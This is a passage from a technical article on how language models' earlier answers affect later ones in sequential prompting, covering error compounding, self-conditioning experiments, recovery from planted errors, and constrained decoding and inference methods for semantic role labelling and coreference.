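Other methods can do about as well as this one without altering the question. When GPT-4o reviewed its first answer once on TempEvalQA-Bi, it reached 93.1% accuracy, three questions short of the 93.8% in the table. On two tests that depend on dates, where the difficulty is partly arithmetic, this method had no clear advantage over step-by-step reasoning. Llama-3-8B scored slightly higher with this method than with step-by-step reasoning on one test (34.0% against 32.3%) and lower on the other (67.3% against 74.0%).

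A later paper, *Better Think Thrice* (2026), cites the method but approaches counterfactuals differently, without writing altered text. It suggests using its consistency test to filter or rerank a model's candidate answers, which would leave the prompt unchanged.

### A second round for missed answers

Hou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse is Better! Fast and Accurate Prompt for Few-shot Slot Tagging*, show the model its successful answers and ask again only where it found nothing. Slot tagging means extracting from a request the details that a program needs. In "book a flight from Beijing to New York tomorrow morning", the departure slot is "Beijing", the arrival slot is "New York" and the time slot is "tomorrow morning". The price slot is empty because the request doesn't mention a price.

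In the first round, the model completes a separate prompt for each slot, such as "arrival refers to", using words from the sentence or "none". Suppose it finds the departure and the time but answers "none" for arrival and price. The second round asks about arrival and price again in separate prompts, each placed after the answers already found, "departure refers to Beijing. time refers to tomorrow morning." Because Beijing is already assigned to departure, New York is an easier answer for arrival, while price should stay empty. The software leaves the other slot's "none" out of each prompt. It never asks about a filled slot again, so a wrong phrase from the first round stays.

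Unlike Flan-T5-XL in the semantic role labelling experiment, this model was trained on such prompts. Hou and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2, already an old model in 2022, on 10 to 500 examples per slot type. To prepare it for the second round, they took correctly filled examples, pretended the model had missed a slot, and trained it to fill the gap.

With 10 examples per slot type, the second round raised F1 by an average of 2.2 points across three collections of restaurant and film queries, but with 500 it made almost no difference. Decoding took more than twice as long with the second round.

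The researchers also trained two separate models, one for each round. On the restaurant queries, the F1 scores were as follows:

| Examples per slot type | One round | Two rounds, separate models | Two rounds, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.4 | 49.7 | 52.1 |
| 50 | 65.3 | 65.7 | 66.8 |
| 100 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| 500 | 76.1 | 76.4 | 76.4 |

With 10 training examples, adding a second round with a separate model raised the score by only 0.3 points. The other 2.4 points came from training one model on both kinds of prompt, which Hou and colleagues think may work like extra training data. So where data was scarcest, most of the gain had little to do with the model seeing earlier answers when it answers.

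The rest of the improvement might not depend on the earlier answers either. With one model and 10 examples, the second round raised recall on the restaurant queries from 38.3% to 42.4% and lowered precision from 69.4% to 67.7%. A model that had simply become more likely to fill a slot would show the same pattern. The training could have encouraged this, since every slot used to train the second round had a value. The ablation doesn't test this explanation, which would require asking a second time without showing the filled slots. Hou and colleagues also didn't count contradictions. When the same word was assigned to two slots, their scoring program kept it for the first and ignored the other.

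The more recent *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) describes a related system that extracts records from text in stages. The system first finds which objects the text mentions, then which details the text gives about them, then the details themselves. In later prompts, it treats the settled parts as fixed and asks the model only about the open ones. Unlike Hou and colleagues' method, it also checks for invalid formats and conflicting values and asks the model to correct them.

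### Which earlier answers help

In all three designs, a useful earlier answer rules out a wrong answer to the new question. If a swallow is not a fish, it probably has no gills. If the wedding came before the move, it didn't come after it, and if the flight leaves from Beijing, it has to arrive somewhere else. Only Kassner and colleagues compared such answers with less relevant ones about the same subject, and they found a difference in consistency.

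An earlier answer about something else can still raise accuracy if it clarifies the task. In *Memory Is All You Need*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2025) had models label sentences from party manifestos as nostalgic or not. Each prompt contained the model's latest 200 labels, right or wrong, with no selection by relevance. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.789 with separate prompts to 0.869, and Llama 3.1's rose from 0.736 to 0.859. Ten worked examples with correct answers gave 0.838 and 0.817, respectively. GPT-4o found 41% of the nostalgic sentences with separate prompts and 81% when it saw its earlier labels, which may have helped it decide how nostalgic a sentence had to be to count. In a similar test on 600 tweets, including earlier labels raised the cost of one GPT-4o run from $0.10 to $14.52.

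Examples similar to the current item usually help more than random ones. *AnnoABSA* (2026), which describes a tool for labelling opinions in text, reports that choosing earlier human annotations by similarity worked better than choosing them at random in every configuration. But when the examples are a model's own outputs, mistakes in them also do more harm if the examples are similar to the current item.

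Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, showed this with three agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks). Each agent stored its finished tasks and looked up the most similar ones for each new task. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the new output resembled the stored output. The table gives the share of tasks that the agents completed correctly, mostly using GPT-4o-mini.

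| What the memory keeps | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the initial examples | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Every finished task as well | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Tasks that a language model approves | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Tasks that match the correct answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Storing every earlier answer gave worse results than adding none, even though the agents saw only the most relevant records. Storing only answers that matched the correct ones worked best, but a user who needs the model's answers doesn't have correct ones to check against. Having a language model approve answers is a practical substitute, and it nearly doubled the score on the medical records task but lowered it on the driving task.

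It may also matter whether the memory holds records of what happened or conclusions drawn from them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared agents that stored past attempts and their outcomes with agents that stored rules inferred from them. Storing the attempts gave better results in seven of nine combinations of model and task. Their own method keeps the attempts, writes new advice for each task when needed, and then discards the advice. It scored highest of all methods tested in seven of the nine combinations.

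The value of showing only selected earlier answers differs greatly between the tasks that Mehta and colleagues studied. In semantic role labelling, there are few earlier answers and any of them might overlap with the next one, so there is little to leave out. Coreference resolution could benefit much more from showing only the answers that share a mention with the new question, but none of these studies tried that.

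## How mistakes spread from one answer to the next

In sequential prompting, a wrong answer stays in the prompt for every later question, so one mistake can lead to others. In "Al requested Bob to give him the pen", "him" is Al. Suppose a model, asked about each pair in a separate prompt, wrongly answers that "him" is Bob, but correctly answers that "him" is Al and that Al and Bob are different people. One of its three answers is wrong, and together they contradict each other. With sequential prompting, the model may conclude from its first answer that "him" can't be Al. Its answers would then be consistent, but two of the three would be wrong.

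### Accuracy over several steps

The simplest model of a sequence gives every answer the same probability $p$ of being correct, whatever came before it, and assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. The probability that all $t$ answers are correct is then $p^t$. At $p = 0.9$, this is 73% for three answers and 35% for ten. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve for the length at which the probability of a flawless sequence falls to $s$:

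$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $s = 0.5$, the length is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy allows much longer sequences.

If mistakes are independent, the formula also applies to separate prompting, so it doesn't describe a drawback specific to sequential prompting. When the model sees its earlier answers, its accuracy on later questions can depend on whether those answers are right. The table shows three hypothetical models that all answer the first of two questions correctly 90% of the time.

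| Accuracy on question 2 after a correct answer | After a wrong answer | Overall accuracy on question 2 | Both answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 90% | 50% | 86% | 81% |
| 95% | 50% | 90.5% | 85.5% |

In the second row, mistakes spread, which lowers question-level accuracy but leaves structure-level accuracy at 81%, because a structure with a wrong first answer has already failed and later mistakes don't change that. In the third row, mistakes spread just as easily, but correct answers also help the model with the next question, so structure-level accuracy rises.

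The AI researcher Yann LeCun applied the compounding formula to single tokens in 2023 and argued that language models can't stay correct over long texts. With a 1% chance of error per token, a text of 100 tokens would be fully correct only 37% of the time. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that most tokens are easy to predict from the surrounding text. They divide $n$ tokens into $k$ key ones, such as those that state facts, and the rest, which have a much lower error rate:

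$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1 - e_{\text{key}})^k \, (1 - e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If $k$ grows slowly or stops growing as the text gets longer, accuracy falls much more slowly than LeCun's argument predicts. This conclusion combines findings from other research, and Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

The same idea could apply to related questions in coreference resolution. With 20 mentions, 19 decisions settle all 190 yes/no questions, because each mention after the first either joins an existing group or starts a new one. If each decision has a 2% chance of error and the remaining answers follow without further mistakes, the whole structure is correct 68% of the time. With 190 independent answers and the same error rate, it would be correct only 2% of the time. However, putting one mention in the wrong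 group can make many of the 190 answers wrong. Semantic role labelling has only about two questions per verb, so nearly every answer is a key decision and separating key decisions from the remaining answers makes little difference.

#### Exposure bias and snowballing

During training, a language model usually predicts each token after correct text, but in use it has to continue its own output, mistakes included. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Arbuzov and colleagues trace the formal description to Bengio and colleagues in 2015. In the same year, Ranzato and colleagues proposed addressing it with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own outputs. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), by Zhang, Press and colleagues, describes a similar problem, in which one false statement by a model leads to more.

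Sequential prompting can recreate the mismatch between training text and prompt, with whole answers instead of tokens. A model may have learned from many texts in which the earlier answers were right and then receive a prompt in which they are wrong.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number from -99 to 99. In each turn, the user named a word and the model had to add its number to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is -31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so only new mistakes lowered the score.

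The main test covered Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give that result, but the model's accuracy on the first turn was well above that. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers or adding them when they had to do only one of the two, so the difficulty lay in keeping track of the total.

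Accuracy could fall because the prompt gets longer or because it contains more of the model's mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier replies are correct, any decline since the first turn must come from the length of the conversation. Any further decline as the share of wrong replies increases must come from the mistakes, since the number of turns is the same.

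Both causes lowered accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a correct history, and it fell further as the researchers added more wrong replies. They call this further decline self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. They suggest that this happens for the same reason that worked examples help. A model tends to continue the pattern in its context, even when that pattern is one of mistakes.

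Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew longer, but they were no better at handling earlier mistakes. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier replies were all correct, but their accuracy declined as the share of wrong replies grew.

The wrong replies were artificial, and models can process inserted text differently from their own. To look for the effect in more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs by AI agents. They judged that roughly 20% of the failures on one benchmark, 33% on another and 48% on a third resembled self-conditioning. These judgements are subjective, and an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it can't do the task.

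### Reasoning before answering

When Sinha and colleagues switched on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier reply was wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task rather than continue the pattern, or that the software may help by removing the reasoning from earlier turns. Instructing Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

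The Qwen3 models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. For a running sum, this is a good way to avoid carrying over old mistakes, since the model can add up all the words again. But the purpose of sequential prompting is to help a model avoid contradicting its earlier answers, and it can't do that if it ignores them.

Reasoning doesn't protect models from every kind of mistake in the prompt. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to the problem they were about to solve and told them to check each one first. Across eight tasks, accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. The table gives some results for 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, with 16 attempts per problem.

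| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7% | 20.2% | 11.1% |

Even when the researchers told the models that the earlier solution was wrong, accuracy on most tasks remained well below its level without an earlier solution. In a number puzzle where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, new attempts resembled the wrong solution more than attempts made without it did. The models had repeated some of its steps, not just its final answer.

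The Qwen3 family did well on the running sum but badly here, probably because a wrong total from 50 turns ago is easier to ignore than a wrong solution to the current problem, which offers a ready-made approach. Related questions fall somewhere in between, because the earlier answer is to a different question but concerns the same sentence and restricts what the next answer can be.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) describes a test of seven open models on difficult multiple-choice science questions, with wrong answers already in the conversation. When the models chose incorrectly, they repeated one of those wrong answers more than 75% of the time. They also became more confident after seeing an answer, even an incorrect one. A user who relies on the model's confidence to find mistakes may therefore miss those carried over from earlier answers.

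An earlier answer can also change how a model interprets its input. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) reports that a speech model perceived the same audio differently depending on how it had previously labeled a speaker's emotion.

### Removing the history or checking it

If earlier mistakes cause new ones, a user can try removing them from the prompt. Sinha and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B keep a running sum, with only the most recent turns left in the prompt. The fewer turns they kept, the longer the model maintained its accuracy. The method suits this task because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns. In coreference resolution, a prompt with only the latest answers could leave out the two earlier answers that determine the next one.

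Asking models to check themselves worked less well. Sinha and colleagues had models check the previous total in each turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step improved in the early turns, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

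Hiding a mistake also doesn't undo its consequences. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that earlier studies of self-conditioning edited conversations in which mistakes couldn't affect anything outside the conversation. If an agent has deleted the wrong file, for example, removing the record leaves the file deleted and the agent unaware of it. The paper also describes an experiment in which agents repeated a failed action most often after the researchers deleted the failed step from their history.

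Suppose a user hides the wrong answer that "him" is Bob from the model but keeps it in the final output. If the model then correctly answers a related question by identifying "him" as Al, the output contains a contradiction that the model could not detect because it couldn't see the first answer. The user would also need to ask the first question again.

### Carried-over errors in conversations

Huang and colleagues tested how often a model needs its earlier replies in real chats. They took 350 conversations of 5 to 10 rounds from public chat logs and had GPT-5.2 and three open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) write new replies with different amounts of history. GPT-5 then compared each reply with one based on the full history. Its quality judgments matched a human's in 74 of 80 cases.

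| History in the prompt | Models with comparable quality | Models that stayed on topic comparably well |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The last exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's messages only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Models could manage with so little history partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense without any. Even among messages that followed up on earlier ones, replies based only on the user's messages won about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2. Many follow-ups contained enough detail for the model to answer from scratch. Summaries often worked better than full replies because they kept the model from repeating old material. They shortened the typical new reply by about a quarter.

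In that comparison, the earlier replies came from the original chats and were written by other models. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies instead, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did better without them. Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still wrote better replies with the full history.

The carried-over errors were often small details. GPT-5.2 used a setting called "jaccard" in code for UMAP, a method of plotting complex data. When the user asked for a different method, t-SNE, the model kept the setting, which is incompatible with the new code. It left the setting out when it couldn't see its earlier replies. Qwen3-4B listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* as novels with child narrators, although adults narrate both, and repeated the mistake in its next reply.

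Open-ended chat, however, differs from structured prediction in that it usually has no fixed set of questions whose answers must obey a constraint. The experiment also used GPT-5 to judge the quality of single replies, not whether they contradicted earlier ones. It is better evidence that models copy things they shouldn't than that users should hide earlier answers to related questions.

### Recovering from planted errors

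A mistake in the context doesn't always lead to another one. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models begin solving mathematics problems, altered something in the first 100 tokens, and let each model continue. In one problem, a worker earned 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated with 1.5, then detected the mismatch with the problem and corrected itself.

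The table shows the accuracy of five of the models on the school math problems in GSM8K and the harder problems in MATH-500.

| Model | GSM8K, unaltered | GSM8K, with planted error | MATH-500, unaltered | MATH-500, with planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
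| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 recovered almost completely from the planted errors, while the smallest models mostly failed to recover. Silver and colleagues warn that these errors may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes, because another model introduced them.

Later experiments with reasoning models gave more encouraging results. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, disrupted the reasoning of nine models at five different points with false facts, wrong steps or irrelevant text. The models usually still reached the right answer in most of their eight attempts. Early disruptions did more harm than late ones, and larger models recovered better. Recovering from some disruptions more than tripled the length of the reasoning.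 Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" often preceded a correction, and rewording that removed such doubts lowered accuracy.

These results look much better than Cheng and colleagues' partly because the two groups chose different problems. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved without disruption, whereas Cheng and colleagues chose problems that strong models solved only some of the time. A model can recognize a false step more easily when it knows how to solve the problem, but a user is most likely to get a wrong earlier answer when the model is unsure.

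The benefit of reasoning also varies by task. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models recovered from 40.8% of their detected failures on MATH-500, compared with 17.8% for ordinary instruction-trained models. On LogiQA2, a test of logic, the ordinary models recovered more often.

In all these experiments, the model could correct the error before giving its final answer. In sequential prompting, the model normally can't change an answer once the next question is asked. If it has already matched "him" with Bob and then correctly identifies "him" as Al, it can either give a correct answer that contradicts the earlier one or a wrong answer that agrees with it. Better error correction could therefore raise both accuracy and the inconsistency rate, unless the user lets the model change its earlier answers.

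### Short sequences of related questions

Older research studied conversational question answering, which is closer to structured prediction than running sums or open-ended chats are. A model answers a series of questions about a text, and each prompt includes the earlier questions and answers. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (2021) reports that accuracy dropped when models saw their own earlier answers instead of the correct ones. But people had written the later questions in response to the correct answers, so after a mistake the next question might not make sense. Questions in semantic role labelling don't have this problem because each can stand alone.

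A model's own earlier answers can still be better than none. *Open-Domain Conversational Question Answering with Historical Answers* (2022) describes a system that searches for relevant texts before answering. It performed better with its own earlier answers than without them, and better still on most measures with the correct ones. Its search results got worse when a weaker model supplied the answers. These results fit the hypothetical model in the third row of the earlier table, which gains more from correct answers than it loses from wrong ones.

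The risk should carry over to short sequences, because one wrong answer can mislead the model on a related question, as the poodle example from BeliefBank shows. The rule against overlaps can also turn one wrong answer into two, even if the model doesn't generally tend to repeat mistakes. The loss of accuracy over 100 turns is much less relevant to a verb with two or three questions, though it could matter for coreference in a long document.

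It is less clear how strong self-conditioning would be after one or two answers. Sinha and colleagues varied the share of mistakes in long histories, but with two questions the history is a single answer, which is either right or wrong. They also did not test constraints between answers. The controls suggested for the semantic role labelling experiment, which put wrong or correct earlier answers in the prompt, would test this if researchers ran them with and without reasoning. None of the experiments described here did this for semantic role labelling or coreference, so it is unknown whether reasoning would stop mistakes from spreading in these tasks while keeping the answers consistent.

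## Why validity is not guaranteed, and what enforces it

Better models may make fewer mistakes in a sequence, but no sequential prompt can rule out contradictions. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities, all of which are above zero. Exposure and a stated constraint only change these probabilities. Once the prompt names Elrond as the giver, a model might lower the probability of "Elrond" as the recipient from 30% to 1%, but it can still give that answer. *RL-Struct* (2025) defines a "structure gap", the total probability of all invalid outputs:

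$$\text{Gap}(\theta) = \sum_{y \notin \mathcal{Y}_{\text{valid}}} P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $\theta$ the model's parameters. Sequential prompting can shrink the gap but can't close it. Common settings drop the least likely tokens, whether or not they are valid. Always taking the most likely answer doesn't help either, because that answer may be invalid. According to *Projectional Decoding* (2026), which concerns code and other software documents, studies consistently find that models break rules about meaning and structure even when the prompt states them.

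Small risks also add up over a sequence. Let $r_i$ be the probability that answer $i$ breaks a constraint when the earlier answers have broken none. The first answer has nothing to clash with, so the probability that $n$ answers form a valid structure is

$$P(\text{valid}) = \prod_{i=2}^{n} (1 - r_i)$$

This formula doesn't assume that the risks are independent, because each $r_i$ is already conditional on the earlier answers. If every later question carries a 5% risk, the structure is valid 95% of the time with two questions, 81% with five and only 38% with 20. To reach 95% with 20 questions, the risk per question would have to be below 0.27%. Most verbs in semantic role labelling have too few questions for this to matter much. But in coreference resolution, a document with 20 mentions has 190 questions, and even a risk of 0.1% per question would produce a contradiction in about 17% of such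 documents. The risk may also grow with each question, since each new phrase has to avoid more words than the one before.

An early answer can leave the model with no good option. Suppose it answers "Who gave something?" with "Elrond gave Aragorn", and the second question asks for the recipient. The correct answer, "Aragorn", overlaps with the first answer. The model can either give it and break the rule against overlap, or follow the rule and give a wrong answer such as "the sword". If the first answer were the whole sentence, the second question would have no valid answer.

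In coreference resolution, such a trap can be hard to see. Suppose a model compares four mentions, A, B, C and D. It answers yes to A and B, yes to B and C, and yes to C and D, but no to A and D. It hasn't broken transitivity yet, because no three mentions have all been compared with one another. However, neither answer about A and C would now be consistent, since a yes would conflict with the answers for C and D and for A and D, and a no would conflict with those for A and B and for B and C. Checking each answer against the rules as it arrives would therefore detect the problem one question too late.

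### Restricting what the model can write

Software can make invalid output impossible by restricting which tokens the model may use, a method many papers call constrained decoding. *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes checking the possible next tokens against a grammar at every step and setting the scores of those the grammar doesn't allow to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero.

The software has to judge an unfinished text, so it checks whether some continuation would make the text valid. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a request for a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. After "1+2", its software rejects a plus sign, because the sum would then contain the even number 2. It allows another 2, because the model could continue to "1+221".

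Commercial services offer this kind of control over format. Anthropic and OpenAI, in documentation pages both titled *Structured outputs*, promise answers that follow a template supplied by the user, with all the required fields and the right type of value in each. Even guarantees about format can depend on the length limit. Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stay Within Your Bounds* that a text may have a valid continuation but run out of tokens before reaching it, so their decoder estimates how far the text is from a valid ending.

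In semantic role labelling, the software could restrict answers to phrases from the sentence. "Elrond gave Aragorn the sword" has five words and 15 possible phrases, counting single words and the whole sentence. The restriction would make the reminder to use only words from the sentence unnecessary, but the answers could still overlap. Mehta and colleagues used a similar restriction for coreference, where Flan-T5-XL could answer only "Yes" or "No". Every answer had the right form, but the inconsistency rate on ECB+ was 80.78%.

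To prevent overlaps, the software also needs the earlier answers. Before each new question, it could remove every phrase that shares a word with them. After "Elrond", 10 of the 15 phrases would remain. It would also have to make sure that each answer leaves at least one word for every remaining question. With three questions, this check would reject "Elrond gave Aragorn the" as the first answer but allow "Elrond gave Aragorn". The model would then have to split "the sword" between the recipient and the gift, which is valid but absurd.

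To enforce transitivity, the software could record which mentions the answers have grouped together and which groups they have separated. Whenever this record implies the next answer, the software would allow only that answer. In the example with four mentions, it would force a yes for A and D. The result would always be a possible grouping, but one wrong yes early could force many wrong answers later.

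Such rules are harder to write into a fixed grammar in advance. *AGDecode* (2026) notes that ordinary grammar-based methods don't cover requirements that depend on context or meaning, and that methods which do are slower and more complex. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains*, consider a rule that $n$ values must all be different. They calculate that a decoder that reads from left to right and stores its progress as one of a fixed list of states needs a state for each of the $2^n$ sets of values it may have used so far, which is more than a million for 20 values. The no-overlap rule raises a similar problem, because the decoder has to keep track of which words the answers have used. Software that updates its list between questions avoids this because it only has to store the one set that occurred.

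Su and Zhang instead store the relations between values directly. They work with diffusion language models, which fill in blanks in any order. In one test, the models had to write records that declared several users and then referred to them. When the decoder enforced only the format, every record was well formed, but 64% to 73% contained a reference to a user who didn't exist. When it enforced the references as well, every record was valid. Even so, only 35% to 42% of the records from two versions of LLaDA matched the instructions, and at most 0.8% of those from Dream-7B did.

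The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that strict restrictions may also block the intermediate reasoning that leads a model to the correct answer. When a model answers questions in sequence, restrictions also leave its earlier answers fixed. If one of those answers is wrong, they can stop the model from contradicting it but can't correct it.

### Finding phrases that don't overlap

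Constrained inference avoids early commitment by choosing answers only after the model has scored several for every question. For semantic role labelling, Mehta and colleagues make this choice by searching for a short path through a graph.

The graph has a node at each end of the sentence and between every two words, so "Elrond gave Aragorn the sword" has six nodes, numbered here from 0 to 5. Each candidate phrase is an edge from the node before its first word to the node after its last word. If $f(t_r, i)$ is the model's score for the phrase it ranks in place $r$ for question $i$, the length of that edge is

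$$s_{r,i} = f(t_1, i) - f(t_r, i)$$

The top phrase for each question therefore has a length of zero, and a phrase that scores two points less has a length of two. The scored phrases from the Elrond example become these edges:

| Question | Phrase | Model's score | Edge | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giver | Elrond | 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Giver | Elrond gave | 1 | 0 to 2 | 1 |
| Recipient | Aragorn | 5 | 2 to 3 | 0 |
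| Recipient | Elrond | 3 | 0 to 1 | 2 |
| Thing given | Aragorn the sword | 5 | 2 to 5 | 0 |
| Thing given | the sword | 4 | 3 to 5 | 1 |

An extra edge of length zero across each word lets a path skip words that belong to no answer, such as "gave". Every path runs from left to right, so it can't contain two overlapping phrases. For example, "Aragorn" and "Aragorn the sword" both start at node 2, and a path can leave that node only once.

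The shortest path alone isn't enough, because a path that skips every word has a length of zero and contains no answers. The program therefore uses Yen's algorithm, a standard method for listing the $K$ shortest paths in order of length, and takes the shortest one that has exactly one phrase for each question.

| Place in the list | Phrases on the path | Length | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elrond (giver), Aragorn (recipient) | 0 | thing given |
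| 2 | Elrond (giver), Aragorn the sword (thing given) | 0 | recipient |
| 3 to 5 | one of the three top phrases | 0 | two answers |
| 6 | none | 0 | all three answers |
| 7 | Elrond (giver), Aragorn (recipient), the sword (thing given) | 1 | nothing |
| 8 | Elrond gave (giver), Aragorn the sword (thing given) | 1 | recipient |

The seventh path is the first complete one, so the program returns the correct answers. The only other complete path has "Elrond gave" as the giver and a length of two. The program also rejects paths that answer the same question twice, such as one with both "Elrond" and "Aragorn" as recipients. In the Keats sentence, the search keeps "financial security" as the thing assured and replaces the answer for what would assure it with the correct one, "lifelong career in medicine".

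This method guarantees that the chosen phrases don't overlap, but it may leave a question unanswered if the list contains no complete path. Incomplete paths can fill the list quickly. If a verb has five questions whose top phrases don't overlap, 32 paths have a length of zero, one for each possible selection of those phrases, and only one of them answers every question. Mehta and colleagues used a list of 20 paths, which could exclude the complete one, depending on how the program orders ties. They acknowledge that a longer list might give better results, but chose 20 as a compromise between accuracy and running time.

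The search also relies entirely on the model's scores. If a model scored "Aragorn" far above the other candidates for giver and "Elrond" far above the others for recipient, the search would return those answers, because they don't overlap.

### Finding groups of mentions

For coreference, Mehta and colleagues use an integer program, a standard type of optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. The variable $y_{i,j}$ is 1 if the program links mentions $i$ and $j$, and 0 if it doesn't. The score of a link is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", so it is positive when the model favours a match. The program solves

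$$\max_y \sum_{i,j} y_{i,j}\, s_{i,j} \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_{i,k} \geq y_{i,j} + y_{j,k} - 1, \quad y_{i,j} \in \{0, 1\}$$

The inequality expresses transitivity. If the program links $i$ with $j$ and $j$ with $k$, the right-hand side is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the program must also link $i$ with $k$. If it makes only one of those links or neither, the right-hand side is 0 or less and the inequality adds no constraint. Each group of three mentions needs three such inequalities, one for each link that the other two could imply. With 20 mentions, there are 1,140 groups and 3,420 inequalities.

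In the example with John Smith, Smith and Jane Smith, the three matches had probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05. If the scores are logarithms of these probabilities, the links score 0.41, 0.41 and −2.94. The possible solutions are:

| Links | Total score | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| "Smith" with both John and Jane, but not John with Jane | 0.81 | no |
| "Smith" with John only, or with Jane only | 0.41 | yes |
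| None | 0 | yes |
| All three | −2.13 | yes |

Any other combination of two links also breaks the rule, so the program links "Smith" to one of the two people. Because both choices have the same score, it picks one arbitrarily and may pick the wrong person.

The integer program always has a solution that answers every question, because making no links satisfies every inequality. If it runs to completion, it also finds the valid grouping with the highest total score. In one document, Flan-T5-XL or Macaw-3B (Mehta and colleagues don't specify which) had correctly linked "T-Mobile" with "carrier" and "Blackberry Curve 8900" with "product", but also linked the phone with T-Mobile. Keeping that link would have required linking all four mentions to each other, so the program removed it.

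Much simpler methods also produce valid groupings. One puts each mention in the same group as the closest mention the model linked it to. On ECB+, this rule lowered Flan-T5-XL's F1 on the yes/no questions from 61.58% to 58.38%, whereas the integer program raised it to 66.06%. Both methods removed every contradiction, so the integer program scored higher because it chose a better valid grouping. On OntoNotes, a collection of news, conversations and other texts, the simple rule did slightly better, with 51.88% against 51.33%.

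Another option is to let the model revise its answers before software repairs any remaining inconsistencies. *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (2026) describes such a system for extracting relations from documents. If the model lists one person as another's spouse but not the reverse, a checker reports the missing relation and the model revises its output. After at most three rounds, a program adds any relations that the rules still require and resolves conflicts. This final step applies the rules directly, so it doesn't depend on the model following the feedback.

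### Where the scores come from

Mehta and colleagues used the model's raw probabilities as scores. Pauk and Pacheco compared five ways of obtaining scores for two tasks, coreference and the moral labelling of politicians' tweets. The tweet task has five themes and 16 roles. For each tweet, an integer program picks the set of labels with the highest total score, subject to the constraints that every role fits the theme and no role repeats.

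In one tweet, a congressman discusses a health care programme for rural veterans. With separate prompts, the model labelled the theme as authority, the programme as providing care and the veterans as being loyal, so each label belonged to a different theme. Inference kept the programme's role, changed the theme to care and made the veterans the target of that care.

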